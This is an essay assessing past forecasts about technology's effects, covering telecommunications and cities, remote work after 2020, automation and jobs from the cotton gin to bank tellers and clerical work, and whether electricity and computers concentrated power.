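Panayides and Kern (2005), in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, reached nearly the same conclusion with a simpler model. The direction of the effect depends on the cross-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in face-to-face meetings for each one per cent rise in the price of telecommunications. Cheaper calls reduce meetings if the elasticity is positive, but increase them and make cities grow if it is negative.

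Gaspar and Glaeser concluded that better telecommunications may increase the demand for cities and meetings, and at any rate do little to replace them. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Econ of Etalk and Cities*, described this result as contrary to what many people expected. Gaspar and Glaeser's evidence included a rise in business travel over the previous 15 years, as information technology spread. Moss adds that the number of conventions in the United States rose 11 per cent between 1992 and 1995, partly because of conventions about information technology.

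These figures are good evidence that electronic contact was not already replacing meetings. They are weaker evidence that it was leading to more of them, because American output also grew by nearly 10 per cent between 1992 and 1995, and economic growth brings more conventions anyway. Gaspar and Glaeser also modelled how people learn, and found that interactive communication works best when ideas are complicated. That would explain why software firms, which had the best tools for working apart, clustered in places such as Silicon Valley and Seattle.

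Jed Kolko, then an economics student at Harvard, reported in the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997) that people in the largest cities used e-mail most, even after he allowed for education. Yet the industries that used e-mail most had moved jobs from the largest cities to smaller ones between 1985 and 1993, though not to rural areas. His explanation was that new products of every kind catch on first in cities, so early use there is a poor guide to the long run. He expected jobs to keep moving to smaller cities. But few offices had e-mail in 1985, so at least part of the shift he measured must have had other causes.

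### Why Detroit lost and New York gained

Kolko looked at cities by size, but what they produced may have mattered more. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, argue that the same fall in the cost of communication hurt cities that made goods and helped those that made ideas. After inflation, a three-minute call between New York and London cost over 99 per cent less in 2000 than in 1930.

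In their model, firms can locate in a city, where land is expensive but communication is easy, or in the hinterland, where land is cheap. Innovators lose most from poor communication and need the least land, so they stay in the city. Manufacturers are split between the two. When it becomes easier to run a distant factory, manufacturers leave, and the city's incomes and property values fall. But ideas become worth more, because their owners can have them manufactured cheaply elsewhere, so more people in the city take up innovation and learn from one another.

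In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, better communication makes a city's land cheaper while the city still has factories to lose. Once the factories have gone, further improvements raise the return to innovation and make land more expensive. Glaeser and Ponzetto think New York and Boston passed through the first stage in the 1970s and later reached the second. A city with few innovators has less to gain when its factories leave, and the model predicts that it will fall behind.

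County payrolls fit this account:

| Share of total payroll | 1977 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, Wayne County (Detroit) | 55% | 20% |
| Manufacturing, Manhattan | 20% | under 6% |
| Finance and insurance, Manhattan | 23%, including real estate | 40% |

In 1977 the average worker in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, earned slightly more than the average worker in Manhattan. By 2002 the Wayne County average was less than 60 per cent of Manhattan's. Across the country, cities with more people in highly educated occupations had faster income growth between 1980 and 2000.

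The evidence is only suggestive, as Glaeser and Ponzetto say. Detroit also suffered from Japanese competition in cars and from the flight of white residents to its suburbs, and educated workers could have helped a city to grow even if telephone calls had stayed expensive. But their model explains how forecasters could go wrong by treating all cities alike. Gilder's forecast that great cities would hollow out looks wrong for New York and San Francisco up to 2020, while the verdict on the internet's effect on cities in general is "mixed".

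### Telecommuting and travel

Forecasters also expected people who worked from home to travel less. *The information highway* (Mokhtarian, 1996) summarised two careful trials, one among California state employees and one around Seattle. Participants travelled 52 to 54 miles on an ordinary weekday and about 13 miles on days they worked from home, or 75 per cent less.

Telecommuting reduced total traffic very little. In 1991 about 6 per cent of California's workers telecommuted, for an average of 1.2 days a week, so only 1.4 per cent of the workforce was telecommuting on a typical working day. Mokhtarian's team estimated that this cut the miles driven in the state by about half of one per cent. Even that reduction would have been smaller if the early telecommuters had not lived twice as far from work as other people.

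She warned that indirect effects could shrink the saving further or even outweigh it. Emptier roads would attract other drivers, new contacts would lead to new trips, and people who commuted less often might move further away. She was similarly cautious about cities, and her forecast was more accurate than Gilder's. She expected metropolitan areas to keep growing and to develop several centres, while some small cities became regional hubs and some people moved to the country.

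Some of the bolder forecasts were poorly supported. Mokhtarian recounts that her colleague Ilan Salomon checked the three sources for a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12 per cent of all trips. One contained no such forecast, and another relied on three more studies, at least one of which also gave no figure.

### Remote work since 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic tested these forecasts on a much larger scale. Video-meeting technology was already common in 2019, but Americans did only about 7 per cent of their paid working days at home. According to surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, the share jumped to about 60 per cent in spring 2020 and then settled at a little over a quarter. Widespread home working had required a change in working habits as well as the technology, because there is little point in one person staying at home if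 the rest of the team expects to meet in the office.

In August 2020 the writer and investor James Altucher declared that New York was "dead forever". He argued that the city had recovered from earlier crises, but that this time office workers did not have to return because they had fast internet connections. The comedian Jerry Seinfeld replied in *The New York Times* that the energy of a city could not be sent over a fibre-optic line. Their arguments were almost the same as those Gilder and Gelernter had made.

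In *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* (2021), Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom tracked where people and businesses moved, using postal change-of-address records and property data from the website Zillow. In the largest American cities, households and businesses left the dense centres for the suburbs, and demand for property moved with them. Far fewer left for smaller cities or the countryside. The "donut" is the resulting pattern of a hollow centre surrounded by growth.

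Ramani and Bloom attributed this to hybrid work, in which people go to the office on some days and work from home on others. Someone who commutes for an hour each way, five days a week, travels for ten hours. If they go in only three days a week, the same ten hours allow a journey of an hour and 40 minutes each way, so they can move considerably further out but can't leave the region. Wells had assumed that people would travel every day, so his limit is further out for hybrid workers.

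It also weakens the effect on traffic, since fewer but longer commutes can add up to the same distance. If we scale Mokhtarian's 1991 estimate to the rise in home working since 2019, driving should have fallen by about 7 per cent, or perhaps half that if the new home workers had ordinary commutes. Federal traffic and population figures show that driving per head was only 2 or 3 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2019. Other things changed over those years, but telecommuting seems to have reduced travel, as forecast, by far less than expected.

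Altucher's forecast of New York's death was wrong within five years, at least for homes. The Census Bureau estimated in May 2025 that the city had gained 87,000 people in the year to July 2024, more than any other American city, although its population of 8.48 million was still nearly 4 per cent lower than in April 2020. Rents recovered faster. The median rent on a new lease in Manhattan fell to about $2,750 in November 2020 and reached about $4,700 in July 2025, according to the estate agency Douglas Elliman.

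Offices have done much worse. Moody's, which tracks commercial property, put the American office vacancy rate at a record 20.7 per cent in mid-2025, up from about 17 per cent before the pandemic. Attendance at leased offices has fallen too. Kastle Systems, a security company that counts pass swipes at office doors, put it at a little over half its pre-pandemic level in ten large metropolitan areas. The verdict on remote work is therefore "mixed" so far, because it has emptied offices more than cities. Toffler now looks close to right about office attendance. His prediction of half-empty towers looked plainly wrong for forty years, but he had allowed a lifetime for it to come true.

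## Did labour-saving machines leave less work?

People who feared labour-saving machines and people who welcomed them have often both expected less work. They could have meant fewer jobs, shorter hours, lower pay or less demand for a particular kind of worker, and a machine can push these in different directions. Single occupations give the clearest evidence, because we know which task the machine took over and can count the workers before and after.

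### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793 to pull the sticky seeds out of short-staple cotton, the kind that grew well across the inland American South. A worker could clean about one pound of it a day by hand and about fifty with a gin.

Before the cotton gin, cleaning was the bottleneck in cotton production. Suppose an enslaved field hand could grow 500 pounds of clean cotton in 300 working days. Cleaning that crop by hand would have taken another 500 days. The gin cut cleaning to ten days, reducing the total from 800 days to 310. But it did not speed up planting, hoeing or picking, so every additional bale needed more people in the fields. American cotton output rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to 73,000 in 1800 and 3.8 million in 1860, and enslaved people grew most of it.

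The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Most of this growth was natural increase, some of which would have happened without the gin. Cotton's effect is easier to see in forced migration. Between 1790 and 1860, slaveholders moved roughly a million enslaved people from older states such as Virginia to the cotton lands further south and west. The gin alone couldn't have caused this, since planters also needed the new British spinning mills to buy the crop.

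There seems to be no dated forecast by Whitney or anyone else that the cotton gin would weaken slavery, though popular accounts sometimes claim that Whitney expected it to. He told his father in September 1793 that the gin would save labour "without throwing any class of People out of Business", which was correct. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that slavery would in time disappear, but this was six years before the gin, and his reason was that free labourers would become plentiful. The gin is a good example of an indirect effect outweighing a direct one, but it doesn't count as a failed forecast.

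### Textiles, steel and cars

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2019) tracked the employment of American production workers in textiles, steel and cars over a century or more. In all three industries, employment grew for decades while machines reduced the labour needed for each unit of output, and then it fell. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans came to use a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in mills weaving broad fabrics, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steelworks. Employment in car-making peaked nearly a century later than in textiles.

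Bessen's explanation is that demand became less elastic as the products became cheaper. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner and curtains are worth less, so people buy cloth for more purposes as its price drops. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from nothing to $10 a yard. At a price of $8, people buy cloth for 20 per cent of those uses. If productivity doubles and the price halves to $4, they buy it for 60 per cent. They are then buying three times as much cloth, so hours of work in the mills rise by half. If productivity doubles again and the price falls to $2, they buy it for 80 per cent. Sales grow by only a third this time, so hours fall by a third, back to their original level.

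His estimates of the elasticity fall from well above one to almost nothing:

| Product | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen describes these figures as very rough. His model accounts for over 98 per cent of the variation in demand per head, but he fitted it to a history he already knew. Many curves that rise and then flatten would fit about as well, and nobody in 1850 could have used one to predict when the turning point would come. Textile factories also took over spinning and weaving that families had done at home, so the growth in mill jobs overstates the growth in textile work. Imports account for some of the job losses in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, though Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing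 demand.

A forecast that machinery would reduce jobs in these industries would therefore count as "reversed later", because it would have been wrong for generations before it was right. The same machinery could also have opposite effects on different industries at the same time. Bessen (2017) found in *Automation and Jobs* that between 1984 and 2007, greater computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing but slight job growth elsewhere. This fits his theory that people already had most of the manufactured goods they wanted, although firms that bought computers may also have differed in other ways.

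Machines have rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its workers and still count as surviving. According to a report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the economist Michael Webb compared the text of patents with job descriptions and found large declines in employment and wages in the occupations most exposed to earlier waves of automation, such as software and industrial robots.

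### Housework

Household appliances saved mostly unpaid labour, so their effect should be measured in hours worked. Thomas Edison predicted in *Good Housekeeping* in October 1912 that electricity would turn the housewife into "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer", who would give less attention to her home because it would need less.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that labour-saving machines had not left housewives with less work. A washing machine made each load easier, but families began to change their clothes more often, and women took back washing they had once sent out to laundries. Much of the labour that appliances and utilities saved had been done by other people. A gas stove, for example, spared husbands and sons from chopping wood but left the cooking to the housewife. Servants also became rarer. Joann Vanek's comparison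 of American time diaries, published in 1974, also found no reduction in housework, with full-time housewives spending about 52 hours a week on it in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

Later research on time use qualifies Cowan's conclusion. The economist Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated the weekly housework hours of all women of working age, including those with jobs. Their hours fell by about 6 between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 by 2005. Men's rose by 13 over the whole period.

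Both findings can be right because women with jobs did only about 26 hours of housework a week, according to Vanek. If the share of women with jobs rises from 20 to 50 per cent, women's average housework falls from about 49 hours a week to just over 40, even if the hours in each group stay the same. Appliances probably helped women take those jobs, but so did smaller families. Women with less time at home may also have left more housework undone.

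The verdict on Edison is "mixed" because women as a whole came to do less housework, as he expected, but full-time housewives did no less for at least fifty years. Ramey also found that housework per person in the whole population rose slightly over the century, so part of the fall in women's housework came from men doing more.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines appeared in American banks in 1969 and spread quickly after the late 1970s. There were 31 per million Americans in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000 (Oks, 2026, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*). A transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller.

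Some people concluded that tellers would disappear. MX (2020), a company that sells technology to banks, quotes a 1973 *New York Times* article in which experts expected machines to replace up to 75 per cent of them. This second-hand report gives no date by which the jobs were to go. Hunt and Hunt (1986) wrote in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* that by the mid-1980s many people were ready to add tellers to the list of declining occupations. Hunt and Hunt did not do so themselves, because customers were using the machines mostly for withdrawals, and they called the future for tellers "extremely cloudy".

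Bessen's article for the IMF (2015) contains the figures that made the case famous. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Multiplying the two changes gives the number of urban tellers relative to 1988:

(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

New branches made up for most of the teller jobs lost at existing ones. A branch with fewer tellers was cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more branches. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards, which gave banks another reason to keep them.

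These figures don't support the stronger claim, made in some retellings, that the cash machine increased the number of tellers. As Conversable Economist points out, many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, so banks would have opened some of the new ones anyway. If they would have opened all of them, with 20 tellers in each, the machines reduced urban teller jobs by 35 per cent. If they would have opened none, the reduction was 7 per cent. The machines could have raised the number only if urban branches would otherwise have declined by more than 7 per cent. These estimates assume that the machines were the only reason branches got smaller, which is unlikely, but they suggest that the pessimists of the 1970s may have had the sign of the effect right and been wrong about its size.

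Published counts of tellers vary so much that they can support almost any story. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers, counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The table continues that series with the Bureau's surveys for May 2004, May 2007, May 2011 and May 2020. The first and last rows are slightly less comparable with the others because the 1982 figure is from an earlier Bureau series that Hunt and Hunt used, and the 2025 figure is from the Bureau's occupational handbook.

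| Year | Tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 471,500 |
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2004 | 552,860 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |

Oks gives much lower numbers, 332,000 in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, because he counts only full-time tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the total at 560,000 in 2010, with 27 per cent working part-time. Part-timers therefore account for about 150,000 of the 228,000 difference, and the rest probably comes from the use of different surveys. The Bureau's totals are better for judging a forecast about jobs because they include part-time jobs.

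They also change one of Oks's conclusions. He criticises Vice-President J. D. Vance for saying that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created, and says there are far fewer. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number in 1970 at just under 300,000. By that figure Vance was narrowly right, although the country now has more than twice as many jobs of all kinds as it did then, and the number of tellers has been falling for years.

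The total fell by 44 per cent between 2007 and 2025, which Oks attributes mainly to mobile banking. Cash machines did some of the teller's tasks inside the branch, but banking apps removed the need to visit at all. The number of branches per head peaked in 2009 and has since dropped by nearly 30 per cent. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

Mobile banking is a convincing explanation for the decline in the 2010s but a poor one for its start. The Bureau's count fell by 10 per cent between 2007 and 2011, when few customers banked by phone. The financial crisis and ordinary online banking are likelier causes for those years. Cash machines may also have contributed later. Marketplace (2017) blamed newer cash machines as well as mobile banking for the loss of more than 100,000 teller jobs in a decade, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects machines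 that can issue cards and detect forged notes to eliminate more.

Official forecasters had all these figures and still misjudged the direction twice. In 1995 the Bureau projected that the number of tellers would fall by about a quarter over the decade to 2005, but it held up. The Bureau then projected a rise of 1 per cent from 2010 to 2020, but the number fell by about a quarter.

People who already had teller jobs may have suffered less than those who would have become tellers later. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job advertisements for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010. The job had been a way into banking for people without a degree, though only 4 per cent of tellers move up to better-paid roles such as loan officer.

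### Computers and office clerks

Forecasters in the 1980s worried about bank tellers as part of a wider concern that computers would eliminate office jobs. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin studied automation up to 2000, and J. David Roessner of Georgia Tech studied clerical jobs in banking and insurance. All three expected office machines to replace far more clerical work than official forecasters expected, and Roessner forecast dramatic reductions in clerical work in those two industries during the 1990s.

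Hunt and Hunt objected mainly that these forecasts assumed a revolution in how offices worked but no change in customers' demand, and so ignored the scale effect of cheaper office work. Offices might also find new work to do, such as redrafting documents that nobody would have retyped before. Hunt and Hunt also doubted the technical assumptions. Leontief and Duchin had assumed that word processors would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500 per cent, based on a short, unsigned article in a trade journal.

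Hunt and Hunt divided the 4.1 million clerical jobs that the United States gained between 1972 and 1982 into three parts. Growth of the whole economy accounted for about 3 million, and faster growth in industries that employed many clerks accounted for another 625,000. The remaining 466,000 came from increases in clerks' share of the workforce within industries. In finance, probably the heaviest user of office computers, a fall in that share removed 138,000 clerical jobs, while growth added 881,000. The calculation can't show how much of that growth was due to computers, but a forecaster who looked only at clerks' share of the workforce could have predicted a fall in clerical jobs in finance while their number was rising.

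Hunt and Hunt forecast that clerical jobs would grow at or slightly below the average rate. They were right about the direction for about twenty years. There were 18.4 million clerical workers in 1982, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2007* (2008) counted over 23 million in a similar group of office jobs. By 2023 that group had shrunk to fewer than 19 million. Changes in classification make the early growth uncertain, but the later fall is too large to dismiss. The pessimists' forecast for the number of clerical jobs looks like another that was "reversed later", although they had expected the fall by 2000.

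### The handloom weavers and Ricardo

Pessimists were right much sooner about Britain's handloom weavers. Machines helped the weavers at first, because spinning mills made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased demand for weaving. The statistician G. H. Wood estimated that about 240,000 people wove cotton by hand by 1820. As factories installed power looms, the number fell to 43,000 in 1850 and about 10,000 in 1860.

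Handloom weavers' earnings fell before their numbers did, from more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 to around 6 in 1830. By 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, pay had already dropped by more than half, largely because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. But the new looms made it impossible for pay to recover, and many weavers stayed in the trade for years on very low pay. Anyone who judged the power loom's effect by the number of weavers in 1830 would have missed most of the harm.

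Factory jobs in cotton rose from about 126,000 in 1820 to 427,000 in 1860, so the factories added more jobs than the weavers lost. Mill owners gave many of the new jobs to women and young people, and few older weavers moved into them. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) similarly concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may force workers into new industries that need different skills.

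The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited workers along with everybody else, apart from the trouble of moving between jobs. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that he had been wrong, and that workers who feared machinery were not simply prejudiced.

He gave an example in which an owner has £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 to pay workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000 for the owner to spend. One year the owner has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year the owner has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of goods. After taking the usual £2,000, the owner has £5,500 left to pay workers, 58 per cent less than before. Most of the workers have lost their jobs, although the owner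 is no poorer.

Ricardo's follower J. R. McCulloch was appalled and wrote to him that if this reasoning was sound, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute Book".

Ricardo's example depends on the owner paying for the machine by cutting the money available for wages. He accepted that owners more often paid out of new savings, and that higher profits could let them hire more people later. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought capital would then go abroad. He had shown that machines could leave less work, but he did not forecast that they would do so in Britain as a whole. The number of people at work there roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century.

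Wages are better evidence for his concern. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated. Wages then grew strongly for the rest of the century. A forecast in 1821 that machinery would enrich owners and do little for workers would have been right for about twenty years, even though the number of jobs kept growing.

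### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes thought less work would be a benefit, provided everyone shared in it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. People would need to work only about 15 hours a week, and many would do so mainly out of habit. He expected machines to cause unemployment, but only temporarily.

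Keynes's forecast about income has already come true. Output per head is now more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and at least seven times in the United States. Working hours have fallen, as he predicted, but by much less. British full-time workers worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and now work between 36 and 37. The current average is about 32 if part-timers are included. Keynes expected a fall of more than 30 hours by 2030, and with four years to go it has been between 10 and 15.

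MX fairly lists Keynes's forecast among predictions that were "overblown", but he got the size of the change wrong, not its direction. He may have expected too much of machines. For people to be four times as rich while working 15 hours instead of 47, each hour of work would have to produce more than twelve times as much. He also underestimated how much people would want to buy. When their productivity rose, they took most of the gain as goods and services and the rest as free time.

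People have also taken some of that free time by starting work later in life, taking longer holidays and spending more years in retirement, none of which shows up in weekly hours. Keynes's forecast is closer to the truth when judged by the share of their lives that people spend at work than by the length of the working week.

### The automation debate of 1964 to 1966

In the 1960s Americans argued over whether the computer would end the need for most workers. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. It described computers and self-regulating machines as a system of "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". The committee expected that jobs would no longer spread income widely enough, so it wanted the government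 to guarantee everyone an income.

Congress set up a national commission on technology and automation later that year. In its February 1966 report, the commission agreed that technology was changing quickly. Output per hour had grown by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent over the previous four decades. But the commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s and early 1960s on too little spending, which governments could correct. It said machines eliminated "jobs, not work". It still took the memorandum's concern for displaced workers seriously, and recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who couldn't find other work.

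The commission was right about the number of jobs. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. A tax cut and the Vietnam War had raised spending, so the fall doesn't prove that private demand alone would have created enough jobs for everyone, but the commission never claimed it would. About 69 million American civilians had jobs in 1964. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) puts total employment in 2024 at 170.0 million, using a slightly wider definition.

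Much of that increase came from population growth. The share of Americans aged 16 and over who had a job rose only from about 56 per cent in 1964 to 60 per cent in 2024. A naive forecast of no change in that share would have been off by about four percentage points after sixty years, making it much more accurate than the memorandum.

The pessimists were closer to right about pay. Average hourly pay for American production and non-supervisory workers, after inflation, was lower in 1995 than in 1973, although output per hour had risen by about a third. Official inflation figures probably exaggerate the fall, and the pay figures leave out employers' spending on health insurance. Trade and weaker unions also held wages down, so machines were only part of the cause. But the commission's evidence that there would be enough jobs did not show that those jobs would pay much better.

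The memorandum was also right that some groups would lose badly. It warned that automation was hitting black workers hardest, which was true in southern farming. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. This removed the field work that the cotton gin had done much to create, and many of the people who lost that work were descended from people whom planters had forced to do it.

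Among all American men aged 16 and over, the share with a job also fell, from about 77 per cent in 1964 to about 65 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share of women with a job rose from about 36 to 55 per cent. Longer education and an ageing population account for part of the men's decline, but the employment rate also fell among men aged 25 to 54. A 1964 forecast of less work would have been right for men but badly wrong for women.

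## Did electricity, computers and the internet concentrate power or disperse it?

People who forecast that a technology will concentrate or disperse power may mean who makes decisions inside a firm, how large the biggest firms in a market become, or how much control states have over their citizens. Power can become more concentrated in one of these senses while becoming more dispersed in another. In the early 1920s, for instance, Henry Ford began moving production of some car parts from his huge Detroit plants to small hydroelectric factories in nearby villages. Seventeen men made screws and carburettor parts in a converted flour mill at Nankin, and 350 made valves at Northville. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, Ford wanted to scatter production while keeping close control at the centre, and he found workers in small groups less prone to agitation.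 The village factories would therefore have made workplaces smaller without shrinking the Ford Motor Company, and they might have given Ford more power over their workers.

### Electricity and industrial concentration

Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state's General Assembly in 1925 that steam power had caused the concentration of industry, mass factory labour and slum cities, and that electric power would undo all three. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand close together. An electric motor could drive a single machine wherever there was a wire. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the critic Lewis Mumford expected electric power to lead to small automated plants in pleasant places, and possibly manufacturing in farmhouses. He also expected industrial leadership to pass from Western Europe and the United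 States to parts of Asia, Africa and South America that had more water power.

Pinchot warned that as power companies connected their lines across state borders, financiers could combine them into a private monopoly that no state government could regulate. He called this monopoly an "evil spider" and said the public would get the full benefit of electricity only if new laws stopped it. His own plan, Giant Power, would have put enormous power stations beside the coal mines of western Pennsylvania, under close state regulation, but opposition blocked it.

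His warning soon proved right. By 1932 eight holding companies ran almost three-quarters of the private electricity industry in the United States by owning controlling shares in local power companies. In 1935 Congress passed a law that made most of them break up.

The hopeful part of Pinchot's forecast is harder to judge. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and about 80 per cent in 1929. The economist Gardiner Means estimated that, over roughly the same years, the 200 largest companies outside banking increased their share of non-bank corporate wealth from about a third to nearly half. Corporate concentration kept rising after the law of 1935. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024) that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations owned about 70 per cent of corporate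 assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. Until the 1970s the rise was strongest in manufacturing and mining.

These figures don't show that electricity caused the concentration. Many of the largest companies were formed by mergers around 1900, when few factories had electric motors. The motor helped small workshops, which could now buy a few horsepower without installing an engine. But it also let large manufacturers arrange their machines in the order of the work, which made assembly lines easier to build. Governments also did little to control the power companies before 1935, so Pinchot's condition was not met for the first ten years. The verdict on his forecast is "undecidable", although the trend after 1935 counts against it.

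Invention & Technology argues that the hopes for electricity were disappointed because people who already had a stake in cities and large factories adapted it to their own purposes. They used it for lifts, indoor lighting and underground railways, which brought more people into the cities. Private power companies neglected the countryside because it was less profitable. One case can't establish this explanation, but researchers who studied computers in large organisations reached a similar conclusion from much better evidence.

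### Computers and middle managers

In November 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980s" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They forecast that computers and new methods of management would lead large firms to centralise decisions again and employ fewer middle managers, while top managers took on more creative work. At the time, firms were doing the opposite, delegating more decisions and hiring middle managers in large numbers. The usual argument for the forecast is that middle managers mostly pass reports up and instructions down, which a computer could do instead.

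Other experts disagreed. *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel, 1970) lists Jay Forrester and Charles DeCarlo among those who expected computers to decentralise firms. Both had in mind social pressures and the need to give individuals a reason to innovate. John Dearden expected no significant change, and John Diebold thought the effect would vary with the situation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *IT in the 1990s* also counts a 1961 article by J. F. Burlingame among the forecasts of decentralisation. Forecasts this varied were bound to include some that later looked right.

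Zannetos and Sertel thought the effect of computers depended on why a firm had delegated its decisions. If top managers understood how their departments affected one another but couldn't keep track of it all, computers would help them take back those decisions. If the work was too poorly understood for anyone at the top to direct it, computers would change little. They also complained that researchers had no good measure of centralisation. A division might win more freedom from head office, for example, while its own managers tightened their control over their subordinates.

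In 1988 a reassessment in the *Harvard Business Review* praised Leavitt and Whisler's foresight. It described an oil company that had cut its management by 40 per cent and a manufacturer that had cut middle management by 30 per cent, with new information systems taking over much of the work. By one estimate, American organisations had shed more than a million managers and professional staff since 1979. But the reassessment pointed out that Leavitt and Whisler had not foreseen the microcomputer, which let firms delegate more decisions while improving control from the top.

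In *The Coming of the New Organization* (Harvard Business Review, 1988), the management writer Peter Drucker described a company in which perhaps six of the 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked what information the managers needed and where it came from. According to *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993), Drucker expected the United States to lose more than 60 per cent of its middle managers over the next decade.

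National figures don't support him. The number of Americans in executive, administrative and managerial jobs rose from about 11 million in 1983 to 19 million in 1998, or from 11 to 14.5 per cent of workers. These figures cover managers at every level, and grander job titles may account for some of the growth, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse in middle management. The redundancies of the 1980s got much more attention than the hiring of managers by growing firms.

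Large American firms became flatter between 1986 and the late 1990s. *The Flattening Firm* (2006), by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, found that the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter over that period in a sample of some 300 firms. But later work by Wulf and Maria Guadalupe attributed the change more to competition than to computers.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed 16 studies of how computers affected middle managers, published between 1960 and 1988. Seven pointed to fewer managers and nine to more. Whisler found that computers had reduced the number of management levels in 19 insurance companies, but at a shoe manufacturer computers cut clerical staff by 17 per cent and increased managerial staff by more than 22 per cent. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the evidence for an increase was somewhat stronger, because those studies were more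 systematic and covered more industries. But hardly any of the 16 studies clearly defined a middle manager, and half measured only something related, such as the level at which people made decisions.

They attributed the conflicting results to differences in who controlled the computers. Top managers tend to use computers to replace middle managers, partly to save money and partly because middle managers can withhold or slant the information they pass up. Middle managers tend to use computers to enlarge their departments, because their pay and standing depend on how many people they manage. Middle managers are also easier to replace if top managers make all the important decisions, because the work left to them is mostly routine reporting, which is easy to automate. If the firm delegates its decisions, computers can take over only a small part of a middle manager's work.

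| Expected change in number of middle managers | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its decisions at the top | Large fall | Small rise |
| Firm delegates its decisions | Small fall | Large rise |

Pinsonneault and Kraemer tested this in *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), a survey of 155 city governments. Cities that used more information technology had fewer middle managers if authority was centralised and more if it was decentralised. The result is more convincing because they had published the explanation four years earlier. A survey can't prove that the computers were responsible, since a shortage of money might have led a city both to buy computers and to dismiss managers. But a shortage of money wouldn't explain why decentralised cities with more technology had more managers.

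### Knowing and asking

The effect also depends on whether a technology makes it easier to communicate or to look up information. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) compares ambassadors with nurses. Ambassadors could once decide on war and peace because it took so long to ask the government at home, but fast communication took that power away. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they can look up the information.

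Bloom and colleagues' model turns on the choice between learning to solve a problem and asking somebody else. Suppose a plant manager faces many kinds of problem, some common and others steadily rarer. The manager can learn to deal with the commonest kinds and refer the rest to head office. If it would cost *a* to learn about every kind and *H* to refer every problem, then learning about a share *z* of the kinds costs

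total cost = a × z + H × (1 − z)²

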